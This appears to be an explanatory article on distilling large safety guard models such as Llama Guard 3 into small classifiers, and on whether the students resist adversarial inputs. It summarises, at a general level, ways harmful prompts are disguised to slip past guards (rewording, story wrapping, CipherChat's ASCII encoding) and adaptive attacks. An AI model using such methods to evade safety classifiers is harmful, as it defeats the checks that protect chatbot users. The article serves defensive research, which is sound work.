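# Distilling a large model into a small domain-specific model, and how well the copy withstands adversarial inputs

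## What does it mean to distil a large model for one task?

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher, so that the student can do some of the teacher's work using much less computation. The method suits narrow tasks because a student trained for only one task can be very small.

One such task is screening, in which a classifier called a guard model reads the prompts people send to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, and judges whether they break a safety policy. Llama Guard 3, which Meta offers for download, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An operator who puts it in front of a chatbot therefore has to run a second large language model on every prompt.

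Running a large model for one task is often too slow or too costly. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, ran Llama Guard 3 on a data-centre graphics processor and measured a peak of 28.8 gigabytes of memory, at a time when phones had between 6 and 12. They then used it as the teacher, training a smaller student model of 435 million parameters on its outputs. The student took a quarter of the teacher's time per token (a word or piece of a word), used 12% of its memory and cost 26% as much to run. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.74 over four public benchmarks, against 0.71 for the teacher. That average slightly overstates the student's performance, because it trailed the teacher on two benchmarks, and one of the two where it led, WildGuardMix, came from the same collection as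 its training data.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) started from the same teacher but wanted a guard for machines with no graphics processor, where models of that size take seconds to answer a single request. Their neural students ranged from about 4 million parameters to half a billion. On a six-core desktop processor, a student with 66 million parameters typically answered in 24 milliseconds, and a compressed version of the half-billion one in 128. The half-billion student stopped 70.8% of the harmful prompts in the test set, compared with 73.6% for Llama Guard 3, a loss of under three points with a sixteenth of the parameters. But a test set written beforehand doesn't measure how well the small model withstands prompts written specifically to fool it.

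### What the student learns from

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The student can be trained on the teacher's top answer alone ("harmful"), which is called a hard label, or on the whole set of probabilities ("harmful 98%, harmless 2%"), which is called a soft label.

Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, trained small, fast models to replace ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers that were too large and slow for a search engine or a hearing aid. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method distillation and gave it its usual form.

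They argued for soft labels because the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but many times the chance it gives to a carrot, and a hard label omits this information. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

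There is a snag, which is that probabilities so close to zero have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T makes the probabilities more equal. As T falls to zero, the top class's probability approaches 1 and the soft label approaches a hard one.

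### The loss, worked through once

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs are from their targets. The standard loss for distillation is a weighted sum of two terms:

L = λ · CE(y, q(1)) + (1 − λ) · T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

The true label is y, and p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the true class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the true label counts; Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low λ. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the second term as a cross-entropy between teacher and student.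 The two versions differ only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so the student learns the same thing from either.

For example, the teacher's logits for a prompt asking how to forge a doctor's prescription might be 4 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Partway through training, the student's logits might be 1 and 0, so it also classifies the prompt as harmful, but with less confidence.

| Temperature | Teacher's probability of "harmful" | Student's probability of "harmful" | KL | T² × KL |
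|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 0.168 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 0.061 | 0.976 |

The true label is "harmful". The student assigns it a probability of 73.1% at T = 1, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. With λ = 0.5 and T = 2, the loss is 0.5 × 0.313 + 0.5 × 0.673 = 0.493.

Multiplying the KL term by T² prevents a higher temperature from weakening the teacher's influence relative to the true label. Training adjusts the student according to the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each logit moves. For the KL term and the "harmful" logit, the gradient is (q − p) / T, which in the example is −0.251 at T = 1, −0.129 at T = 2 and −0.042 at T = 4. After multiplication by T², the three values are −0.251, −0.517 and −0.676, and they level off at −0.75 as T grows. Hinton and colleagues showed that in this limit the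 student matches the teacher's logits by least squares, provided that each model's logits average zero.

A small student may need a lower temperature. When Hinton and colleagues cut the digit-reading student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than anything higher or lower. With 300 units or more, every temperature above 8 did about equally well. Their explanation was that a student much too small to copy everything gains from ignoring the classes the teacher rates as very unlikely.

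It is less clear how much of this applies to a guard model. The BMW argument is about the pattern among many wrong answers, but a harmful/harmless verdict has only one wrong answer, so the soft label adds only a single number, the teacher's confidence. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues, who tried several temperatures on their guard, got the best results at zero (hard labels). Cruz Filho and colleagues also trained on hard labels, over seven categories of harm, so neither guard needed the soft-label term in the textbook formula above.

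### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often the student gives the same output as the teacher, whether or not that output is right. Stanton and colleagues measure it as the share of inputs on which the two models' top answers match, and as the average KL divergence between their outputs, which also reflects differences in their lower-ranked answers.

The first measure, how often the student agrees with its teacher, is easy to misread because accurate models agree whenever both give the right answer. If three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the original student agrees with the original teacher more often than the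 second student does.

In their experiments, mostly on image classifiers, fidelity was surprisingly low. A small digit-reading network could copy another of the same design with over 99% agreement. A larger network, trained to copy its exact twin on photographs in 100 classes, agreed with it far less often, even though a student built exactly like its teacher has the capacity to compute everything the teacher does. Fidelity was also low in a text task, sorting film reviews by sentiment. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports agreement that is always below 100%. Poor copying can even help. The student in the photograph experiment scored higher than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to match the teacher.

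A perfect copy of a guard model would also copy its mistakes. Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard 3 flags personal information too rarely, and a perfect student would miss the same prompts. For the same reason, they never let Llama Guard 3 label their test set. If they had, the scores would have measured agreement with Llama Guard 3, which would have scored perfectly by definition.

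Independent labels make it possible to measure the student–teacher gap, which is the difference in performance between the two models on the same inputs under the same conditions. On the harmful prompts of Cruz Filho and colleagues, the teacher outperformed the student by 2.8 points. On the harmless prompts, the half-billion-parameter student did better, with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged) of 3.8% against the teacher's 4.8%, although this is a difference of only six prompts out of 600.

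### Inputs made to cause errors

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed or written to make a model err. With images, the attacker can usually alter every pixel, but each by no more than a small amount ε (commonly 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale), so that the classifier's answer changes but a person still sees the same picture. This bound makes experiments easier to control, because every attacker works under the same rule and can use the model's gradients to search for the most damaging change within it. That is one reason much of the controlled evidence on robustness comes from image classifiers.

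The size of a change to a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes, since replacing one word can alter the meaning of a sentence and a long paraphrase may preserve it. An attacker who wants to get a harmful request past a guard rewords it, wraps it in a story or disguises it. The main constraint is that the chatbot behind the guard must still understand the request. The CipherChat attack, for instance, converts harmful instructions into ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use for letters. Llama Guard 3 and the student model of Lee and colleagues both did badly against this attack before further training.

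Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The two often don't add up to 100%. Suppose a guard catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts as first written, and an attacker rewrites those 900 and gets 300 through. The attack success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%. Robust accuracy on the harmful prompts is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, because the guard also missed 100 before the attack.

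Both figures depend heavily on where the attacks came from. A fixed attack set is a collection of adversarial inputs gathered in advance and shown unchanged to every model under test. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 3,000 prompts from the public collection ALERT as a fixed set, and their three strongest students matched Llama Guard 3 on it within the margin of error. An adaptive attack is developed against the particular model or system under test, usually by watching how it responds and trying again. An attack is adaptive only relative to its target, so a prompt tuned against one model becomes part of a fixed set when a tester replays it against another.

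Adaptive attacks make the student–teacher gap harder to measure because each model faces its own final inputs. "The same inputs" therefore has to mean the same starting prompts, and "the same conditions" has to include the attacker's resources and access, such as the number of tries and how much of the model the attacker can see.

### Two meanings of "adversarial distillation"

The term "adversarial distillation" has two unrelated meanings. In machine-learning papers, it refers to training on attacked inputs. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, describe the aim as passing robustness from a large, robust teacher to a compact student. They use the usual min–max scheme, in which an attack searches for the input change that raises the loss most, and training then lowers the loss on the changed input.

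In policy writing, "adversarial distillation" means covertly copying someone else's model by collecting its answers through the interface offered to customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts this with authorised distillation, which a company does on its own models or under licence. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 used the phrase in the covert sense, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* discusses the memorandum and a bill in Congress that would authorise sanctions on the copiers. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused six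 Chinese companies of the practice, while granting that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. The worry is that a copier gets a model's abilities without its safeguards, which has little to do with whether a distilled model withstands attack.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) has a similar-sounding title but is about another idea, that distillation at a high temperature might by itself protect a network against altered images. The machine-learning sense, training a student to match a teacher's outputs on attacked inputs, is more clearly called robust distillation.

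## How is a small model trained on a large model's outputs?

To build its own small guard model, an operator collects prompts, has the teacher judge them, corrects the judgements it knows to be wrong, trains the student, and sets the score at which the guard blocks a prompt. A mistake in any step carries over into the finished guard.

### From prompts to a working guard

The training prompts should resemble the ones the guard will receive in use. Real traffic contains few harmful prompts, so operators usually take some from public collections and have a language model write more, as Lee and colleagues did. The training set also needs harmless prompts that look suspicious. Without examples like "how do I kill a Python process?", a student can learn to flag any prompt containing the word "kill".

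Generated prompts tend to repeat one another, so 100,000 of them may be no more varied than a few thousand written by people. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on fine-tuning language models, lists the usual precautions for synthetic data: mixing in human-written text, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality. Removing duplicates also matters for testing, because a near-copy of a training prompt in the test set raises the student's score even though the student is no better at handling new prompts.

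Next, the teacher labels each prompt. Llama Guard 3 outputs its verdict as a word, so the operator can keep the word as a hard label or use its probability as a soft label. Many commercial models return only text, which rules out full soft labels. The labels also depend on the teacher's policy, a written list of forbidden content. If that list differs from the operator's own rules, every label is wrong in the same direction where the two disagree. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new labels have the same fault.

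To find such errors, people have to label some prompts themselves and compare. A random sample of 500 is enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two points. Checking only the teacher's low-confidence labels takes less work but misses its high-confidence errors. Llama Guard 3's tendency to pass personal information is a systematic error, which an operator can fix by relabelling that whole category. Reviewers who check only prompts the teacher passed will find missed harms but no false alarms, so their corrections make the student flag too much. If the student learns from soft labels, the correction has to replace the teacher's probabilities as well as the true label, or the two terms of the loss will train the student towards different answers.

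Training usually starts from a small language model already pretrained on general text. The main measure to watch is the loss on human-labelled prompts, because the loss on teacher-labelled prompts can keep falling after the student has learned everything useful and started learning the teacher's mistakes.

Finally, the trained student gives each prompt a probability of being harmful, and the operator blocks every prompt above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice, because harmful prompts make up a much larger share of the training set than of real traffic. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. If the student catches 70% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless prompts, it raises 700 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones. If it catches 55% at a threshold of 0.9 and wrongly flags 0.5%, it raises 550 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

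Operators usually set the student's threshold by running it on harmless prompts held back from training and choosing the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 such prompts, only ten score above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could be half the target or nearly double it. The teacher's threshold can't be relied on instead, because a student's probabilities can be much higher or lower than its teacher's on the same prompts. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacked prompts but also more harmless ones, so a student can appear more robust than its teacher merely because its operator set it to block more.

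### Labels or written reasoning

A harmful/harmless label, whether hard or soft, gives the student very little to learn from. If the teacher writes out its reasons, the student has far more to learn from, often hundreds of tokens per example.

In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had a large language model give a short rationale with each answer, then trained much smaller models to produce both. After training, the small model could answer without writing the rationale. This matters for a guard model, which would lose most of the speed that made it worth distilling if it wrote 200 tokens before each verdict.

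The benefit that reasoning can bring is clearest in mathematics. In *The Distillation Game*, a study of how AI companies might stop outsiders from copying their models, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
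|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The very large gain on GSM8K has at least two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The reasoning gives the student more to learn from than the answer alone, and a student trained on reasoning also writes reasoning when tested. One problem says that Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months and asks how far he drives in nine years. A student that writes out its steps can first find that a year has three such periods, then that he drives 111,000 miles a year, and then multiply by nine. A student trained to give only the answer has to produce 999,000 straight away. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from writing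 out intermediate steps. The starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model was also failing to answer in the expected form.

The written steps do seem to be what matters. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence in which the model's owner rewrites its reasoning before releasing it. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the same student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while about 90% of the released answers were still correct. In the public data, the rewriting had shortened the median solution from 240 words to two.

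The teacher's strength mattered less. With reasoning from an open model of 7 billion parameters, the student reached about 57% on GSM8K, slightly more than with reasoning from any of the three commercial models. On MATH, reasoning from the commercial models added one to five points over plain answers. Adding explanations to a guard's training data is therefore unlikely to produce a fifteenfold gain. Judging a prompt may need some reasoning, particularly when an attacker has disguised the request, but it rarely needs a chain of calculations in which every step depends on the last.

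Bad reasoning in the training text does a lot of damage to the student. Another defence makes a teacher's text less useful to students by changing how the teacher selects words, which sometimes makes it repeat one word throughout a solution. Training on this text lowered the student's GSM8K score to 34%. The score recovered to 52% when Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to examples whose gradient pointed the same way as the gradient on a held-out set of problems. In a separate run, deleting solutions with long repetitions or stray foreign characters raised the score by under three points. The weighting made no real difference on undamaged text, so an operator has little to gain from it if the teacher doesn't use this defence.

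### Why errors compound in students that write

A student language model can be trained on text its teacher generated in two ways. It can treat each token in that text as the correct answer, which is a hard label at every position, or it can match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, which is a soft label at every position. With both methods, the student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue text it generated itself.

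Suppose the student writes T tokens (T is now a length, not a temperature) and that, as long as the text so far is what the teacher would have written, it goes wrong at each token with probability at most ε. After its first mistake it is in a situation that its training never covered. In the worst case it gets every remaining token wrong. If the first mistake comes at token t, that makes T − t + 1 wrong tokens, and the probability of a first mistake at any given t is at most ε. Adding up over all positions gives

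expected wrong tokens ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

which grows as εT². With ε at 0.1% and a text of 100 tokens, the bound is about 5 wrong tokens. For 200 tokens it is about 20.

A student can also practise on its own text while a teacher corrects it. If this brings its error rate down to at most ε in the situations it gets into, the expected number of wrong tokens in a text of T tokens is at most εT. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.2 for 200. Ross and Bagnell described the quadratic problem in 2010 for machines that learn by imitation, such as a program that learns to steer a car by copying a human driver. The DAgger method, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the next year, lets the learner act, asks an expert what it should have done in each situation, and retrains it on the expert's answers.

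The linear figure assumes that mistakes are recoverable, so that one wrong token doesn't ruin the whole answer. It also assumes that the student can reach the same ε on its own text, errors included, which a small model may not manage. The quadratic figure is a worst case, because real models often recover from a slip. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, cite conflicting work on how serious the mismatch is, including a 2019 paper that found it less serious than feared.

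None of this affects a guard that outputs a single verdict, for which T is 1. It does affect one that reasons first.

### Letting the student write and the teacher mark

Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea behind DAgger to language models and called their method generalised knowledge distillation. Each training step uses either answers the student generates for a batch of inputs or ready-made answers from a fixed set. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position in each answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. When the student generates all the answers, the method is called on-policy distillation ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model's way of acting).

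The experiments used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. On average, the students improved about twice as much as with the older methods: 2.1 times as much in summarising news, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. In summarising, a student trained the new way on 5% of the articles, with no human-written summaries, did better than one trained the older way on all of them. These models were weak by today's standards, and the teacher solved only 27.9% of GSM8K.

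The method does not specify how to measure the distance between the two models, and the choice matters most when the student is too small to match its teacher. The loss in the previous section used the forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. The reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), weights each difference by how often the student would produce that output.

Suppose a teacher model gives explanations for its verdicts in one of two equally good wordings and very occasionally garbles them together. Suppose also that the student model can't learn to keep the wordings apart, so training can only bring it to one of two compromises.

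| | Wording A | Wording B | Garbled mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student that covers both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that picks one | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both wordings, even though 40% of its output is garbled. The student that picks one has a high forward KL because it almost never produces wording B, which the teacher uses about half the time. That term alone adds 0.49 × ln(49) = 1.91. Reverse KL is lower for the student that picks one. Rarely producing wording B barely changes its reverse KL, whereas the garbled text adds 0.40 × ln(20) = 1.20 to the other student's.

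Reverse KL therefore tends to produce cleaner but less varied text. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better for teaching a student to follow many kinds of instructions, forward KL did well on arithmetic, and a blend of the two worked best for translation. The choice matters less for a harmful/harmless verdict, because even a small student can output any pair of probabilities, and both measures are zero when its probabilities match the teacher's.

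### What on-policy distillation costs, and when it fails

On-policy distillation has since become a standard part of training large language models. Reports on Qwen3, MiMo and DeepSeek-V4 describe using it. *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025, gives the clearest public account of the method's costs.

In one method, the small model (the student) generates an answer, and the large model (the teacher) processes it in a single pass. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of the others. Averaged over many answers, this reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models. In one example, the question was how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as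 pure arithmetic. The tokens that began each error in its reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The final answer was also wrong but received almost no penalty, because it was likely given the preceding text.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written answers, and it reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with teacher-written answers alone would have taken about two million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's answers already exist. Qwen's developers had earlier reported 74.4% with on-policy distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning, with distillation using a tenth of the processor time.

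These results are more about training with little compute than about compression, because the teacher was the same size as the student. Thinking Machines had planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used Qwen3-8B instead because it worked slightly better.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues) points out that it is still unclear when the teacher's token-by-token feedback helps and when it does harm. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way it goes wrong. The teacher scores only tokens that the student has written. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.1%, it will write that token about once in a thousand tries. Even when it does, the token's probability barely changes, because the change is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the token's current probability.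 That factor is 0.148 when p is one third and 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Training can therefore suppress the student's current choices without teaching it the ones the teacher would make.

In the most striking case Zhang and colleagues describe, the student and the teacher used different tokens to mark the end of an answer. Training suppressed the student's marker but never taught it the teacher's, so its answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. The two models' next-token probabilities still overlapped heavily, because the teacher also tended to keep repeating when given repetitive text to continue. They call this "spurious agreement", and it is another reason not to take high fidelity as proof that a student performs well.

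Giving both models the same end marker fixed that problem. The more general fix is to train the student on teacher-written answers first, which raises the probability it gives to the teacher's preferred tokens. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL wherever the student gave those tokens too little probability, because forward KL raises a token's probability at a rate set by the teacher's probability for it. This raised average accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.4 to 2.5 points and made each training step at most 7% longer.

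### Distillation traps

The distillation loss can also favour a student's incorrect answers over its correct ones. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had small Gemma and Qwen models answer each question 16 times and checked which attempts the loss favoured. On fairly hard mathematics with Gemma, it favoured an incorrect attempt for 23% of questions. On a set of graduate-level knowledge questions with Qwen, it did so for 60% of questions with a teacher of 8 billion parameters and 66% with one of 32 billion, so a bigger teacher didn't help. The loss is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so the result depends on the answer's length as well as its quality.

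They describe four other traps, all of which concern the loss itself:

- When the loss covers the whole vocabulary, common words such as "the" dominate it, even where neither model is at all likely to use them.
- The amount to learn per token depends on the task. The two models differed by 0.1 to 0.2 per token in mathematics, where most tokens are nearly forced, and by 0.6 to 1.1 in open-ended writing.
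- A loss that scores only the tokens actually written throws away the teacher's opinion of all the alternatives.
- Estimating the reverse KL from teacher-written text is hopelessly unstable. The estimates ran from almost exactly zero to about 100 billion.

To see what happens when distillation fails, Zhan and colleagues then retrained the teachers to keep answering correctly, but as differently as possible from how a small model would answer. The Gemma teacher still solved 65% of the fairly hard mathematics problems, but its student's score fell from 41% before distillation to 17% after.

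The damaged students failed in three ways. On factual questions, they gave fluent, confident and false answers. On reasoning problems, they often reached the right answer, checked it unnecessarily, and changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher took over from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time, so the student had already written what it needed and went wrong by continuing. A guard that failed this way would correctly decide that a prompt was harmful and then reverse that decision. Students also got stuck repeating short phrases or failed to follow the required format.

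These students learned from sabotaged teachers, so we can't infer from their failures how often ordinary distillation goes wrong. But ordinary teachers in the same experiments also did some harm. The Qwen student solved 52.6% of the fairly hard mathematics problems before distillation, 46.0% after standard supervised fine-tuning, and 50.2% after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. It improved, to 61.5%, only when the teacher had first been retrained to answer more like a small model.

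## Does a student trained only on ordinary inputs resist attack as well as its teacher?

A student trained only on ordinary inputs usually resists attack less well than its teacher. It learns how the teacher responds to those inputs, but an attacker looks for different ones. In experiments with image classifiers, some robust teachers passed on most of their resistance through unaltered pictures, but others passed on very little. Several student language models gave more unsafe answers after training on a teacher's answers than before.

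### What agreement on a test set leaves open

If a student guard gives the same verdict as its teacher on 1,000 prompts taken at random from an operator's traffic, the operator can be 95% confident that the two models disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts. That could still mean up to about 300 disagreements in 100,000 prompts, and an attacker may need only one. The estimate also applies only to traffic of the same kind, so if none of the 1,000 prompts used ASCII codes, the operator learns nothing about how the student judges prompts that do.

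Training examples have the same limitation. One student may learn that requests to forge a prescription are harmful, and another that prompts containing both "forge" and "prescription" are harmful. If every training prompt on the subject uses those two words, both students match the teacher on all of them. They differ when someone describes the forgery in other words, and nothing in the training set favours the student that would recognise that request as harmful.

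Even when a test set does include the weak spot, the average score can hide it. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, split a task's inputs into region A, where the student has the lower loss, and region B, where the teacher does. The difference between the two models' total risk R (their expected loss) is then the sum of two parts:

R(student) − R(teacher) = [R_A(student) − R_A(teacher)] + [R_B(student) − R_B(teacher)]

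The first bracket is zero or negative and the second is positive. Each region is weighted by its share of the inputs, so the student matches or beats its teacher overall when its weighted advantage in A is at least as large as its weighted deficit in B.

For example, suppose region A holds 95% of a guard's traffic and region B holds 5%. The teacher classifies 90% of prompts correctly in A and 80% in B, while the student classifies 91% correctly in A and 60% in B. Out of 2,000 test prompts, the student gets 19 more right than its teacher in A and 20 fewer in B. It trails by one prompt overall, or 0.05 points, which no operator would notice. But if an attacker sends only prompts from region B, the student's accuracy is 20 points lower than its teacher's, and it makes twice as many mistakes.

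Feng and colleagues studied average performance, not attacks. They wanted students that beat their teachers, so they tried to shrink the student's deficit in B while keeping its advantage in A. In their method, Scheduled Checkpoint Distillation, the student copies, in turn, versions of the teacher saved during fine-tuning. At each stage, the method picks the version with the smallest sum of two KL divergences, one between that version and the best teacher and the other between that version and the current student.

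Feng and colleagues also weight each training example separately. If a fine-tuned student has loss L_S on an example and a fine-tuned teacher has loss L_T, the weight on copying the teacher is L_S / (L_S + L_T), and the rest goes to matching the true answer. The weight is 0.75 when the student's loss is three times the teacher's, and 0.25 when it is a third of the teacher's. They report that some of their students outperformed the fine-tuned teacher on tasks including question answering and text classification. But the weighting can emphasize region B only through examples already in the training set. If the student is weak on disguised prompts and the set contains none, no example gets a higher weight because of that weakness.

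### More labels don't guarantee a closer copy

In tests by Stanton and colleagues on photographs in 100 classes, having the teacher label more inputs, and more varied ones, improved the student's agreement with the teacher only slightly at best. The teacher was the averaged outputs of five networks, and the student was a single network. With ordinary cropping and flipping of the training photographs, and a temperature of 4, the student agreed with its teacher on 84.5% of test photographs. They tried many other ways of varying the photographs, and the best raised agreement to 86%. Training on random noise or on unrelated pictures made the student worse on every measure.

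Students taught by a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so much of the agreement came from both models being right. The variations that produced the most accurate students did not produce the most faithful copies. A student can therefore generalise well while disagreeing with its teacher on about one photograph in seven.

Missing examples were only part of the problem, because the students didn't fully match their teachers even on the photographs they had trained on. A small network copying a teacher with the same architecture agreed with it on 79% of the training photographs after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A matching set of weights existed, but training from a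 random start didn't find it. So a student may differ from its teacher because the examples don't fully determine its behaviour, or because training doesn't make it match the teacher on those examples. Extra labels help with the first problem but can make the second worse, because agreement on the training set fell as the set grew.

### When clean pictures carry robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether students trained only on clean (unaltered) pictures inherit their teacher's robustness. They used CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. They attacked the students with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in 20 small steps, each in a direction that raises the model's loss, and keeps every pixel within 8 brightness levels of its original value, the usual limit. PGD uses the gradients of the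 model under test, so each student faced an attack made for it.

Some teachers had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, in which every training picture is freshly attacked. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that also trains the network to give the same output on a clean picture and its attacked copy. The students were trained only on clean pictures and the teachers' soft labels for them. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, WideResNet 46 million and MobileNetV2 2.3 million.

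| Teacher | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attacked | Student | Student: clean | Student: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0% | ResNet18 | 94.92% | 0% |
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
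| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The teacher trained only on ordinary images had no robustness to transfer. When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet18, a student with the same architecture retained about 90% of its robust accuracy, and one with a fifth of the parameters retained 86%, although neither student was trained on adversarial images.

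Goldblum and colleagues suspected that a robust teacher gives better probability estimates for attacked pictures, but that doesn't explain how the student learns about attacked pictures from clean ones. A plausible explanation starts with the margin, which is the top class's logit minus the next highest. If the margin on a picture is 4 and an attacker can reduce it by at most 0.3 for each brightness step, 8 steps remove at most 2.4 and the answer stays the same. If each step can remove 1, four steps are enough to reduce the margin to zero.

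Soft labels give the student the size of the teacher's margin at each training picture. Differences between the labels of similar pictures also give some indirect indication of how quickly the margin falls around each one. To fit many moderate margins that change gradually, the student's output may have to change gradually too. With hard labels, the student only has to put each picture on the correct side of the decision boundary, and its output can change as steeply as possible between pictures.

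Several of their other results fit this explanation. The MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy was 32% when it trained without cropped or flipped images, and 38% when it trained with both, each altered copy having its own label from the teacher. (The caption to these figures names WideResNet as the teacher, but the scores match the ResNet18 experiment.) The exact temperature mattered little, as the student scored 35% at T = 1 and between 38% and 39% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100.

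True labels did far more damage. The standard distillation loss gives them a weight λ, which Goldblum and colleagues had set to zero.

| Weight on the true label | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 5% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 10% | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 50% | 92.14% | 2.73% |

Moving from zero to the 10% setting greatly improves the student's clean accuracy but reduces its robust accuracy by four fifths, a loss that an engineer looking only at clean accuracy would miss.

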